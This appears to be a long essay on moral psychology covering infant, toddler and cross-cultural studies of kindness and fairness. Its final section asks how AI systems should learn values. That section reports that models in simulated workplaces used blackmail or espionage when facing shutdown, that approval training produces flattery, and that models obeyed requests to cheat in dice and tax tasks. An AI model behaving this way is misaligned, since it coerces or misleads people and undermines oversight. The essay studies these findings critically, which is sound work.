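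Zettler suggests that people who see others break rules without consequences learn to think of themselves first. This is plausible, but the study can't establish it. *Dark personality traits flourish in these specific environments, huge new study reveals* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the participants had chosen to take an online personality test, and that the researchers did not know how long they had lived in their current location. Countries with a lot of corruption also differ from Denmark in many other ways. Even careless answers could create a small difference, because most people reject statements such as "My own pleasure is all that matters", so someone who ticks boxes at random will look more selfish than average.

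### Strangers' kidneys

At the opposite extreme, some people give a kidney to a stranger, accepting major surgery, pain and a small risk of death. A few hundred Americans do this each year, or one or two in every million adults. Many others may be equally generous but medically unsuitable, or may never have thought of it, so these figures don't measure how rare such generosity is.

In 2014 Abigail Marsh and colleagues compared 19 such donors with 20 other people. The donors' right amygdala was larger on average and responded more strongly to frightened faces, the reverse of what several studies have found in psychopaths. This supports the idea of a single spectrum from callousness to altruism. But the study included few donors, and Shane and Groat found no difference in the amygdala between their high and low scorers.

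Psychopathy also includes fearlessness, which can help people do good. Sanz-García and colleagues mention a survey in which people with dangerous jobs, such as firefighters and police officers, had more psychopathic traits than people with safer ones. Jacklyn Lucas needed nerve as well as concern for his comrades when he dived on the grenade.

In a 2017 study, Kruti Vekaria, Marsh and colleagues asked kidney donors and other people to imagine a list of 100 people, from the one closest to them down to someone they hardly knew. The participants then chose between keeping money for themselves and sharing it with a person at some position on the list. In such tests, the value people place on a gift usually falls with distance according to

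v = V / (1 + kN)

where V is its value at no distance at all, N is the recipient's position on the list, and k is how steeply the person's generosity declines. Suppose k is 0.05 for one person and 0.01 for another. They value a dollar for the person closest to them almost equally, at 95 and 99 cents. For the hundredth person, the values are 17 and 50 cents. The donors' generosity declined much less steeply than other people's. Hume thought that almost everyone's kindness fades quickly beyond family and friends, and these donors seem to be among the exceptions.

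## Are moral traits inborn, learned or specific to a culture?

Mencius thought that some concern for others appears before anyone teaches it, while Xunzi thought that people are born with appetites and learn the rest. The age at which a trait appears can't settle the question by itself. Babies learn quickly, so a trait that appears at ten months may already owe something to experience, and untaught traits can appear late, as beards do in the teens. Still, if very young infants care how others behave, that is some evidence against Xunzi's view.

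### Helpers and hinderers

The best-known evidence comes from *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. Babies watched a wooden shape with large eyes try to climb a hill and keep slipping back. One character pushed the climber up, and another pushed it down. When offered both characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Babies showed no such preference when the characters pushed an object that did not seem to be alive. Hamlin later argued, in *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers*, that people have an innate "moral core" that stays essentially intact throughout life.

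Damian Scarf and colleagues offered a simpler explanation in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012). In the original show, the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, and babies may simply like bouncing. When Scarf's team made the climber bounce at the bottom, babies preferred the hinderer. Hamlin replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015) that babies can't tell the climber is trying to reach the top unless it looks up the hill. In Hamlin's experiments, babies preferred the helper when the climber's eyes pointed toward the top, but not when its eyes rolled loosely.

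Later, 37 laboratories on five continents used the same procedure to test 1,018 babies aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, and 567 gave usable results. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues report in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) that 49.34% of the babies who saw the climber chose the helper, about what chance would produce. Even if only half of the 567 saw that version, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so the true figure for this procedure is very unlikely to be close to the original ones. Hamlin was the senior author, so the result is hard to blame on hostile researchers.

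The original result may have been a fluke, or babies of this age may not yet have learned to tell good conduct from bad. But Reinecke (2025), in *Are babies moral blank slates?*, points out that the laboratories showed a film, whereas the babies in 2007 watched a live show. Film can't be the whole problem, because when Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed babies recorded puppets over the internet, the babies looked longer at a puppet that returned a lost ball than at one that took it away. Those babies were older, though, and the study measured looking rather than reaching.

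*Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* combined 181 results from 4,036 infants and found that 64% preferred the kinder character. If some infants always prefer the kinder character and the rest choose at random, only 28% have a real preference, because half of the other 72% would pick that character by chance. Larger studies found smaller effects, which often happens when small studies with weak or null results go unpublished, although the analysis found no sign of that here. Most of these results are consistent with a weak preference that infants show with some displays but not others.

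Five-day-old babies may distinguish helping from hindering. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (2025), Geraci, Surian and colleagues showed newborns two films side by side, one of a ball helping another up a slope and one of a ball pushing another down. Fourteen of 18 newborns looked longer at the helping, as did 14 of another 18 in a repeat, but the researchers lost access to the hospital before they could repeat the comparison with lifeless balls. Newborns have had almost no chance to learn what helping is, so the result is hard to explain by experience. But the meaning of a longer look at that age is unclear, and Geraci and colleagues leave open whether it has anything to do with morality.

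None of these experiments tests whether babies are kind, since a purely selfish animal would also benefit from staying near helpers and away from bullies. Babies also stop showing a reliable preference when characters are inconsistent, as real people are. Woo and colleagues found this with puppets that behaved one way four times and the opposite way once.

### Toddlers who pick things up

Helping someone is better evidence of kindness than reaching for a helper. *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2006) tested whether 24 children aged 18 months would help a man with small difficulties. He dropped a marker and couldn't reach it, or walked into the closed doors of a cabinet with his arms full of magazines. In the comparison condition, he threw the marker down on purpose. Twenty-two of the 24 children helped at least once, on average within about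 five seconds. In 84% of cases they acted before he looked at them. They seldom fetched what he had thrown down on purpose, so they weren't just playing at fetching.

Rewards don't seem to make toddlers more helpful. In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007), toddlers handed over an out-of-reach pen just as often whether or not they got a toy in return. Those who had helped kept helping when they had to climb over obstacles. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* cites later work in which rewards made toddlers less helpful. In the 2007 study, chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda also passed a stick to a person they hardly knew, and eight of nine released a chain so that another chimpanzee could reach food. If chimpanzees help too, the tendency to help probably began before humans existed.

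Young children are much less generous when they have to give up something they want than when helping is easy, such as handing a man his marker, which many children find fun. In 2008 Ernst Fehr, Helen Bernhard and Bettina Rockenbach let Swiss children choose whether to keep two sweets or give one to another child. About 9% of three- and four-year-olds shared, compared with 45% of seven- and eight-year-olds.

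Warneken and Tomasello thought that 18-month-olds were too young to have had much encouragement to help. But *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* argues that helping grows out of everyday interactions with parents, who encourage and praise it early in the second year. In *Helping Infants to Help*, Vreden, Köster and colleagues (2026) followed 273 infants in three cultural settings, including rural Uganda, because mothers encourage helping differently from place to place. According to *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, toddlers in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru help strangers unasked, but how often they do so varies by country.

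Older children follow local custom more closely. In *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers*, children nearly everywhere mostly gave physical help, but German children were far more likely to explain the task as well, as middle-class German parents do. Bailey House and colleagues reported in 2013 that young children in six societies were about equally willing to give up food for another child. From middle childhood, their choices diverged across societies and came to resemble those of local adults. Peter Blake and colleagues found in 2015 that children in seven countries came to refuse a deal that gave them less than another child, but older children in only three of those countries also refused a deal that gave them more. Children's objection to unfairness may therefore be close to universal only when they are the ones who get less.

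### Who should receive kindness, if it evolved

Biologists have several explanations for how helping could spread among animals that compete to leave offspring. The explanations are compatible, but they imply different limits on who gets help.

William Hamilton worked out the mathematics of helping relatives in 1964. A gene that makes its bearer help can spread if

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, both counted in expected offspring, and r is their relatedness, roughly how much likelier the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene by descent. Take Mencius's child at the well. Suppose that the child has a 50% chance of drowning without help, that a rescuer would certainly succeed but has a 10% chance of dying, and that both could otherwise expect equally many offspring. Then b is 0.5 and c is 0.1, so rescue pays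 when r is above 0.2. For a full brother or sister, r is 1/2 and the gene spreads. For a first cousin r is 1/8, so rb is about 0.06 and it doesn't.

Hamilton's rule predicts that people will love their relatives and feel very little love for strangers. A mother may want only her child's safety, and natural selection may have given her that desire because it spread the genes underlying it. The rule doesn't require rescuers to calculate or to care secretly about genes. Whether such an origin discredits a moral feeling is a separate question.

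Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that reciprocity extends help to non-relatives, because helping benefits the helper if the favour is likely enough to be returned. If the helper gives up one unit and a returned favour is worth three, the chance of getting it back must exceed one in three. We would therefore expect people to be good to neighbours, resent cheats, and care little about travellers they will never see again. Reputation gives people a reason to help more widely, since onlookers may reward them later, but only when someone is watching.

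That makes anonymous gifts and emails about lost wallets puzzling. One explanation is that people's feelings evolved in small groups, where secrecy was rare and a stranger might well reappear. In 2011, Andrew Delton and colleagues used computer simulations to show that generosity toward apparent strangers can evolve if wrongly rejecting a future partner does more harm than wasting one favour. The explanation is plausible, but it risks being stretched to fit any generous act, as the egoist's appeal to hidden rewards can be.

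Competition for partners may explain why kindness often feels uncalculated. If people can choose whom to hunt or trade with, a fair person gets more offers than a greedy one, and someone who helps without calculating the advantage seems especially safe. Actually being uncalculating may be the best way to appear so. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes Tomasello's related theory that early humans had to find food together and so had a direct interest in the welfare of possible partners. Neither theory predicts much kindness toward those with nothing to offer, such as disabled foreigners or animals.

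Charles Darwin suggested in 1871 that tribes whose members sacrificed themselves for one another would defeat other tribes. But selfish members still do better within each tribe, so self-sacrifice could spread this way only if competition between tribes was fierce enough to outweigh that advantage. Many biologists doubt that it was, because marriage between neighbouring groups keeps mixing their genes. Differences in customs survive intermarriage better because newcomers adopt the customs of the group they join. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich therefore think that groups competed mainly through their cultures.

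If war made people kind, they should be kind mostly to their own side. Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu pooled 212 results in 2014 and found that people cooperate more with members of their own group than with outsiders, by about a third of a standard deviation. The gap seemed to come more from favouring insiders than from wanting to hurt outsiders.

Richard Wrangham, a British primatologist, argues in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019) that humans can be both gentle and murderous because there are two kinds of aggression. Reactive aggression is an impulsive response to an insult or a threat, and humans show little of it. Chimpanzees attack members of their own community hundreds of times as often as people do. Proactive aggression is planned, and humans are very good at it. Wrangham thinks that once our ancestors could talk, groups of men conspired to kill violent bullies, and that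 over thousands of generations these killings made the species more docile. The same ability to plan together also made ambushes, executions and massacres possible.

Wrangham's account fits the behavior of Police Battalion 101 better than any theory in which violence means losing control. But the evidence for the prehistoric executions he proposes is indirect. It consists mostly of reports of such killings in recent small societies and changes in the human skull that resemble those in domestic animals. Biologists disagree about whether domestic animals share a common set of changes. Wrangham's distinction between reactive and planned aggression could still be right if his account of how they evolved is wrong.

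### Fifteen societies and one game

Most experiments on fairness have used students in rich countries. In the late 1990s, Joseph Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. In the game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with an anonymous partner from the same community. If the partner accepts, each gets the proposed share. If the partner refuses, neither gets anything. If both players cared only about money, the partner would accept any offer above zero, and the proposer, expecting this, would offer almost nothing.

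People didn't play like that in any society, but their play varied from one society to another. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered 26% on average and almost never refused an offer, while the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia offered 58%. Students usually offer between 40 and 50%. Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets or depended more on working with others outside the family. Lamalera's crews need one another to catch a whale and have detailed rules for dividing it, whereas a Machiguenga family can live largely by itself. Within a society, a person's own wealth or dealings with markets explained little of the variation in offers.

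In the ultimatum game, some people among the Au and Gnau of New Guinea offered more than half of the money, and their partners turned it down. Accepting a large gift there puts a person in debt to the giver, so refusing may be prudent even if it looks spiteful or foolish to an economist.

The samples were small, and an offer can reflect fear of refusal as well as a sense of fairness. The game also does not measure generosity in daily life. The Hadza of Tanzania share meat widely but made low offers, perhaps because much of their sharing happens in front of people who demand a portion. The experiments do rule out a single human standard for a fair split, at least when the money comes from a visiting researcher.

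### What people praise and whom they blame

In 2019, Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for moral agreement. They expected people everywhere to approve of seven kinds of cooperation: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting others' property. Of 962 relevant passages, 961 treated the behaviour as good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where a man could win respect by openly taking things from others, because it showed that he feared nobody.

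This agreement is impressive, but ethnographers had not recorded all seven norms in every society, and Curry's team counted only what people praise, which may differ from what they do. A village may often condemn theft because theft is common there. The norms also barely cover how to treat outsiders. A raider who burns the next village can be brave, loyal to his group and obedient to his chief, and the men in Milgram's laboratory who gave what they believed were 450-volt shocks were deferring to a superior. Neither honesty nor reluctance to harm strangers is a separate norm on the list.

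People disagree more about blame. In 2016 Clark Barrett and colleagues told stories of wrongdoing to 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale. In one story, a man takes someone else's bag from a market, either deliberately or because he thinks it is his. People in Los Angeles judged the deliberate theft far more harshly, but people on the Fijian island of Yasawa judged the two almost the same. This may be because many Pacific societies discourage speculation about what other people are thinking. Intentions mattered to some extent in most places, but the view that an accident is no crime is partly learned from one's own society.

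### The Ik

The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among the Ik in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda in the mid-1960s. In *The Mountain People* (1972), he described parents who turned their children out at age three, and people who snatched food from the mouths of the old and laughed when others were hurt. He concluded that love and kindness are luxuries people can do without, and he recommended breaking up the Ik and scattering them in small groups. Many readers thought the book showed what human nature is like without manners.

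Turnbull had arrived during a famine. The linguist Bernd Heine, who worked with the Ik in the early 1980s, reported that Turnbull knew little of their language, relied on informants who weren't all Ik, and got basic facts about their life wrong. Cathryn Townsend and colleagues later lived with the Ik and found that they had a saying in praise of sharing and believed in earth spirits who watch whether people share. In a study published in 2020, Ik who played a dictator game gave about as much as people elsewhere.

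Some of what Turnbull reported may still be true. Starving people do neglect one another, and Mencius likewise blamed bad harvests for bad conduct in young men. Turnbull's mistake was to generalize from how the Ik behaved in a famine to their character, and then to human nature. It would be the same mistake to meet the Ik only in a good year and conclude that humans are generous by nature.

### Capacities, norms and conduct

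Even conduct is quite similar around the world when helping takes little effort. For a 2023 paper, Giovanni Rossi and colleagues studied recordings of everyday life in eight languages on five continents. People asked for small favours, such as passing a knife, about every two minutes, and others complied seven times as often as they refused. Most of the people recorded were relatives or friends.

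Willingness to help strangers varies more from place to place. In a 2001 study, Robert Levine, Ara Norenzayan and Karen Philbrick compared how often passers-by in 23 large cities helped someone who had dropped a pen, a man with a bad leg who had dropped his magazines, and a blind man waiting to cross the road. People helped 93% of the time in Rio de Janeiro and 40% in Kuala Lumpur. The rates for particular cities are rough, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

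The capacities to notice another's need, to help and to resent unfair treatment are therefore the best candidates for traits shared by the whole species. They appear early and in very different societies, and at least one of them, helping, has a parallel in apes. Some norms are nearly as widespread in their general form, but societies differ on how far they extend and what counts as breaking them. Conduct toward strangers, especially when it requires a sacrifice, depends much more on where people grew up and whether they have had enough to eat.

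## Should AI systems learn from what people do or from what people think they should do?

A developer could try to give an AI system human values by letting it watch people. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes someone's choices and infers the goal that best explains them. The usual assumption is that people choose well apart from random slips, but people also make the same mistakes repeatedly. A system that made this assumption about the Princeton seminarians would conclude that most of those who were late cared more about punctuality than about a groaning man, and would then help them reach their talks faster.

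### One walk past a doorway, four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a system could infer people's goals without assuming anything about how well people pursue them. They divide the explanation of a person's conduct into two parts that nobody can observe directly. The reward function R describes what the person wants, by giving every action in every situation a score. The planner p turns those wants into actions, and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. Together they produce the policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation:

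p(R) = π

Take the woman who passes a man slumped in a doorway on her way to work. Suppose that she stops whenever she has time and walks on whenever she is late. At least four explanations fit her conduct perfectly, and an assistant that wanted to serve her would behave differently under each:

| What she wants | How she pursues it | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| To help people and to be on time | Fairly well, but hurry makes her overlook things | Remind her to leave earlier, or call for help on her behalf |
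| Exactly what she does | Perfectly | Change nothing |
| The opposite of what she does | As badly as possible | Stop her from helping on the days when she has time |
| Nothing | By a habit that no goal would alter | Anything at all, since no outcome is better for her |

The last three rows come from Armstrong and Mindermann. In the second row, R gives a score of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and the planner always picks the highest score. The third row puts a minus sign in front of both parts, so what she does scores −1 and the planner always picks the lowest score. In the fourth row, every action scores 0 and the planner produces the same conduct whatever the scores are.

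Watching her for longer doesn't help, because all four explanations make the same predictions. The assistant also has no safe option, because whatever it does, some goal that fits the evidence would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

Scientists who face several explanations of the same facts usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the goal and the planner. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce her conduct, and the three odd ones contain almost nothing else, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. The sensible one is longer because it must also specify which of her acts are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Its mirror image, in which she wants to abandon the man and arrive late but keeps failing at both, is only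 two minus signs longer.

One weakness in the argument is the claim that the sensible explanation is longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples and call a conjecture. But their result about the mirror image doesn't depend on this claim, and it is a serious problem by itself, because a system that can't tell a goal from its opposite can't be trusted to serve that goal.

People routinely infer one another's goals without much trouble because they start with assumptions. When Darley and Batson read some seminarians' anxiety as a sign of inner conflict, they assumed that distress after an act shows that the person wanted something else. This is reasonable, but looking anxious is also behavior, and an anti-rational agent could look anxious too. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and think that people must share many of them. Developers would have to supply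 these assumptions to a machine.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that AI can't become ethical just by learning from existing choices, because even a correct inference about what people want would leave open whether they ought to want it. He also asks whose choices a system should learn from, and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical. Callousness is a matter of degree, so excluding very callous people requires someone to decide how callous is too callous, which is a moral judgment that the data doesn't contain.

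### Kinder than people, and more passive

Large language models first learn by predicting text rather than by observing people directly, and that text records what people do but also what they praise, excuse and invent. In the most common method of further training, raters compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. So a model can end up behaving differently from the people who wrote its text.

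Economic games suggest that language models often act more generously than people do. In the dictator game, people give away about 28% of their money on average. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, gave 46.4%. But its generosity was easy to change. It gave 49.1% when the prompt described a generous player and 22.1% when a single word was changed to describe a selfish one. In a trust game, where an investor sends money to another player and hopes to get some back, the model sent only 16.4% of its money. Zhang and colleagues could raise this to 43.2% or cut it to 2.8% by adjusting the model's internal activity along a direction they had found in the dictator game.

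*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists 15 studies that compare models with people in games, many of them using GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models were usually fairer or more cooperative. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. Teo thinks that models repeat the textbook solutions to famous games, while people use mental shortcuts. That can't explain the models' generosity in the dictator game, where the textbook solution for a selfish player is to give nothing. A more mundane explanation is that a model loses nothing by giving away imaginary money.

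Newer models may be less generous. One study on Teo's list found that models with stronger reasoning played the ultimatum game more like the selfish player of economic theory than like people.

People often judge harm they cause by acting more severely than equal harm they allow, and in moral dilemmas, language models show this bias more strongly. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared four models with 285 Americans on 13 dilemmas, including whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the models recommended inaction more often than people did. They also leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice, which didn't happen with people. On nine other problems, such as whether to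 save water in a drought, the models' answers were more altruistic than people's.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 218 pairs of dilemmas designed to separate a preference for inaction from a preference about the outcome. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is lying in the road in pain, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend will kill it only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" both times, first to asking and then to stopping the friend, has no consistent view about the deer, because it leaves the deer to suffer in one case and has it killed in the other.

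In 6% to 55% of the dilemmas, depending on the model, the models recommended inaction in both versions. Lee and colleagues had picked dilemmas likely to bring out this bias. The average rate was 30% on the dilemmas they kept and 12% on those they rejected. In each of three model families, the larger model was less biased. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it recommended intervening in both versions of another 23% of the dilemmas, so it contradicted itself in 29% overall. Llama 3.1 70B chose inaction in both versions more often than Gemini but contradicted itself in only 16%.

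Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of one model, Llama 3.1, to find the source of the bias. Only the version tuned as a chatbot showed it. The version that had only learned to predict text didn't, and neither did a version with further training on data from psychology experiments. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, blames training that rewards what a company and its users consider good behaviour in a chatbot. This is one family of models, and tuning a chatbot involves more than ratings, but the explanation is plausible because a cautious answer looks sensible on its own, and a rater who sees only one version of a dilemma can't notice that the model would contradict itself on the other.

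All such comparisons are fragile. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", a difference that should not affect a moral judgement.

### How a mild taste for flattery grows

Raters also teach models to flatter. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites studies in which models trained for approval learned to agree with users even when the users were wrong. People say they want honest answers from AI, but in the moment they tend to reward answers that agree with them.

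A small bias among raters can become a large one in the model. A standard way to learn from comparisons is to give each answer a score r, and to assume that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose that raters choose a flattering answer over a frank one 60% of the time. Scores fitted to those choices would rate the flattering answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The developer then trains the model to earn high scores, with a penalty of weight β for drifting from its original behaviour. The best strategy under this penalty multiplies the original odds of flattery by e^(0.41/β). With β at 0.1, a model that originally flattered half the time would do so about 98% of the time, even though the raters chose the frank answer in 40% of cases.

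Developers treat flattery as a defect and try to train it out of AI systems. In doing so, they favor what people say they want from an AI system over what the same people reward.

### Cheating by proxy

Learning from instructions has a similar problem, because people ask others to do things that they wouldn't do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid 597 Americans up to six cents for each of ten die rolls, depending on the number reported. Some people reported their own rolls, and others had a machine do it:

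| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| By choosing examples for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same figures. The 95% is far above the 39% that Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimated in Zurich, probably in part because the die appeared on a screen and the sums were tiny. The 15% comes from a slightly harsh measure, which counted turning the dial a single notch away from accuracy as cheating. Still, the pattern fits what the Zurich students did when they claimed four francs instead of five, because the dial let people ask for profit without explicitly requesting a lie.

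So an AI system would infer that people hardly care about honesty if it learned their values from the dial, but that they care a great deal if it learned them from people's own reports.

When people wrote instructions in plain language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked no more of machines than of human helpers. In another experiment, on declaring income for tax, people wanted machines to declare 83% of the income and human helpers to declare 85%. Machines and human helpers differed more in how they responded. People told to cheat as much as possible obeyed only about 25 to 40% of the time, although refusing cost them money. The models obeyed about 95% of the time in a dice task and 60% in the tax task.

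These were models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Köbis and colleagues made them more honest, most effectively by adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's message. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was much less effective for three of the four models. The models would have done better here by copying human conduct, since most of the human helpers refused.

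### Is blackmail just hard bargaining?

Anthropic's researchers found that many leading models resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage in simulated workplaces when their goals conflicted with the company's or when they faced being shut down. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue that this behavior should not be surprising. They use the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that human relationships are of four kinds: sharing within a group, obeying and protecting within a hierarchy, taking equal turns, and trading at a price.

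On this account, blackmail combines the last kind with hierarchy, because the blackmailer imposes terms like a superior and names a price like a trader. Sornette and colleagues place it at the far end of a range that includes ultimatums, debt traps and take-it-or-leave-it contracts from a monopoly. Human writing is full of such bargains, so a model learns that people with leverage and few other options often use threats. They say that training on human ratings makes cooperative behaviour more prominent but leaves the coercive patterns in place, and that these can return when the stakes are high.

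The theory is a good answer to people who see a blackmailing model as alien, but a weaker explanation of when models will blackmail. Sornette and colleagues report no experiment, and they can attribute any act of kindness to one pattern and any threat to another. They also go too far in calling some recent trade negotiations indistinguishable from blackmail. Two threats can have the same payoffs but differ in whether the person making them has a right to carry them out, and much of what people mean by blackmail depends on that right.

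Safety depends partly on whether training changes a model's conduct beyond situations like those it trained on, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) reports experiments with older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas almost eliminated its own misconduct in a test with fictional dilemmas. Giving advice is quite unlike facing a dilemma, so the training had evidently carried over. But training a model directly on cases resembling the test improved its results on the test and not in separate audits. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in narrow contexts.

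Training therefore does more than Sornette and colleagues suggest, though not dependably. A model exposed to text about extortion will probably keep the capacity to write a threatening letter, which most adults also have. Training can weaken its disposition to write one, but often produces something like the local traits that John Doris finds in people, which hold only in particular kinds of situations.

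### Preferences and roles

If conduct is a poor target, developers could use people's preferences instead. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Preferences are attractive because they are easy to collect and seem to let people speak for themselves.

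But people can prefer things they don't value. The shoppers who used another door to avoid the Salvation Army collectors preferred the detour, though few would have said meanness was good. The strongest objection is that some sincere preferences are harmful. Kazeev and Phan cite UNICEF's estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A system that adopted local preferences would endorse hitting children wherever most parents approve of it.

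Those two figures also show how far parents' conduct can differ from their beliefs, although the gap looks wider because UNICEF counts verbal aggression as "violent discipline". An AI system that copied what parents do would be harsher than one that copied what they believe.

Some of Kazeev and Phan's evidence is weaker. They also count it as a failing of European values that 68% of people in the European Union agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but people can agree that this is true and hate that it is.

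An AI system can also change the preferences it is supposed to follow. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) points out that widespread use of AI may shift the norms by which people later judge it. After years with a flattering assistant, people may find frank ones rude and rate the flattering one as better aligned.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target for AI systems and propose that the systems follow norms suited to their social role. The people affected would negotiate and agree on those norms. This approach works well for Köbis's dice experiment. A good bookkeeper serves the client's interests but doesn't falsify the accounts, however the client words the request, and a machine that does a bookkeeper's work could follow the same rule. The developer's task is also easier, because it requires an account of good bookkeeping rather than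 of everything that people value.

However, the norms of a role are only as good as the people who set them. Most of the men of Police Battalion 101 also did what their role required. Kazeev and Phan object that if some of the parties hold harmful values, negotiation may legitimize those values. Many of the new roles have no settled norms yet, and copying the human ones may not work. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how others would judge various ways of dividing money. People considered offers in a dictator game less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf than when a person did, although the most approved split was the same. They also thought it more acceptable to reject a language model's offer in an ultimatum game than a person's, but they had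 no objection to a language model rejecting an unfair offer from someone else.

### Written principles and a minimum standard

A developer can also write down how the system should behave. Anthropic does this in what it calls a constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and explains why. In one method of training on such principles, a model judges answers against them, which replaces some human ratings. Outsiders can read and criticise a text much more easily than thousands of separate ratings. Explaining the reasons may also help, since Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about the constitution reduced misconduct.

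Principles that settle hard cases are difficult to choose. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) note that a short list leaves much to interpretation, while a long one may contradict itself. A constitution is also direct evidence only of what its writers approve of, and indirect evidence of how the model behaves. If alignment training often generalises poorly, even an admirable constitution is a weak basis for predicting what the model will do.

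Kazeev and Phan want developers to train AI toward what people aspire to, instead of treating preferences as the main target. They propose that a system should solve the user's actual problem as competently as possible while remaining accurate, honest and lawful. Refusing a request never violates these requirements, but it achieves nothing, so it is a last resort. Beyond these requirements, systems could adapt to local customs and to reasonable disagreements, for example over how much weight to give family or independence.

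The order matters most where a lie would help. A patient who overestimates a treatment may take it more faithfully, so a system optimized only for results would learn to exaggerate. Kazeev and Phan rule this out by making honesty a limit rather than a good to weigh against others. An assistant should never assert something false, so it may draft a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a testimonial. If the law requires it to leave something out, it should leave out as little as possible and disclose the omission where it can.

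Kazeev and Phan answer the charge that this is a Western list by appealing to outside checks. They argue that accuracy depends on the facts and competence on results, and that neither depends on a vote. They concede that the decision to rely on such checks comes from a particular tradition. That concession seems reasonable, and most people who ask a doctor or engineer for advice would accept the same checks.

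A worse problem is that the list omits compassion, fairness and reluctance to harm. Kazeev and Phan use corporal punishment to discredit preferences, but they also report that it is lawful in the home in over 130 jurisdictions. If a father in one of them asks for an effective way to make his son obey, an accurate and honest system would have to tell him that beatings damage children, but the four standards wouldn't require it to refuse if he still wanted to go ahead. Kazeev and Phan say that separate safeguards against lawful but harmful requests would remain. The system would then rely on those safeguards to prevent the harm, and somebody would have to choose them by some other method.

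### Who chooses the ideals?

Every alternative to copying what people do relies on someone's view of how people ought to behave. Those views deserve some suspicion, because people may profess ideals partly for show. Daniel Batson's volunteers who flipped a coin and ignored the result knew what was fair. Insincerity is only a limited objection to using ideals as a standard, because a rule against lying can be good even if the person who recommends it is a liar. But it does mean that developers can't assume people will enjoy, or pay for, a system that lives up to what they say they want.

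It is harder to settle who may legitimately choose a system's values when it isn't practical for everyone to take part, a question Van Lier and colleagues raise. At present a company usually chooses them, and at least one elected institution has in effect accepted values that a private company wrote. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament uses Anthropic's models to give access to its archives, and that it chose them because of the company's claims about its constitutional method, which no independent body had evaluated.

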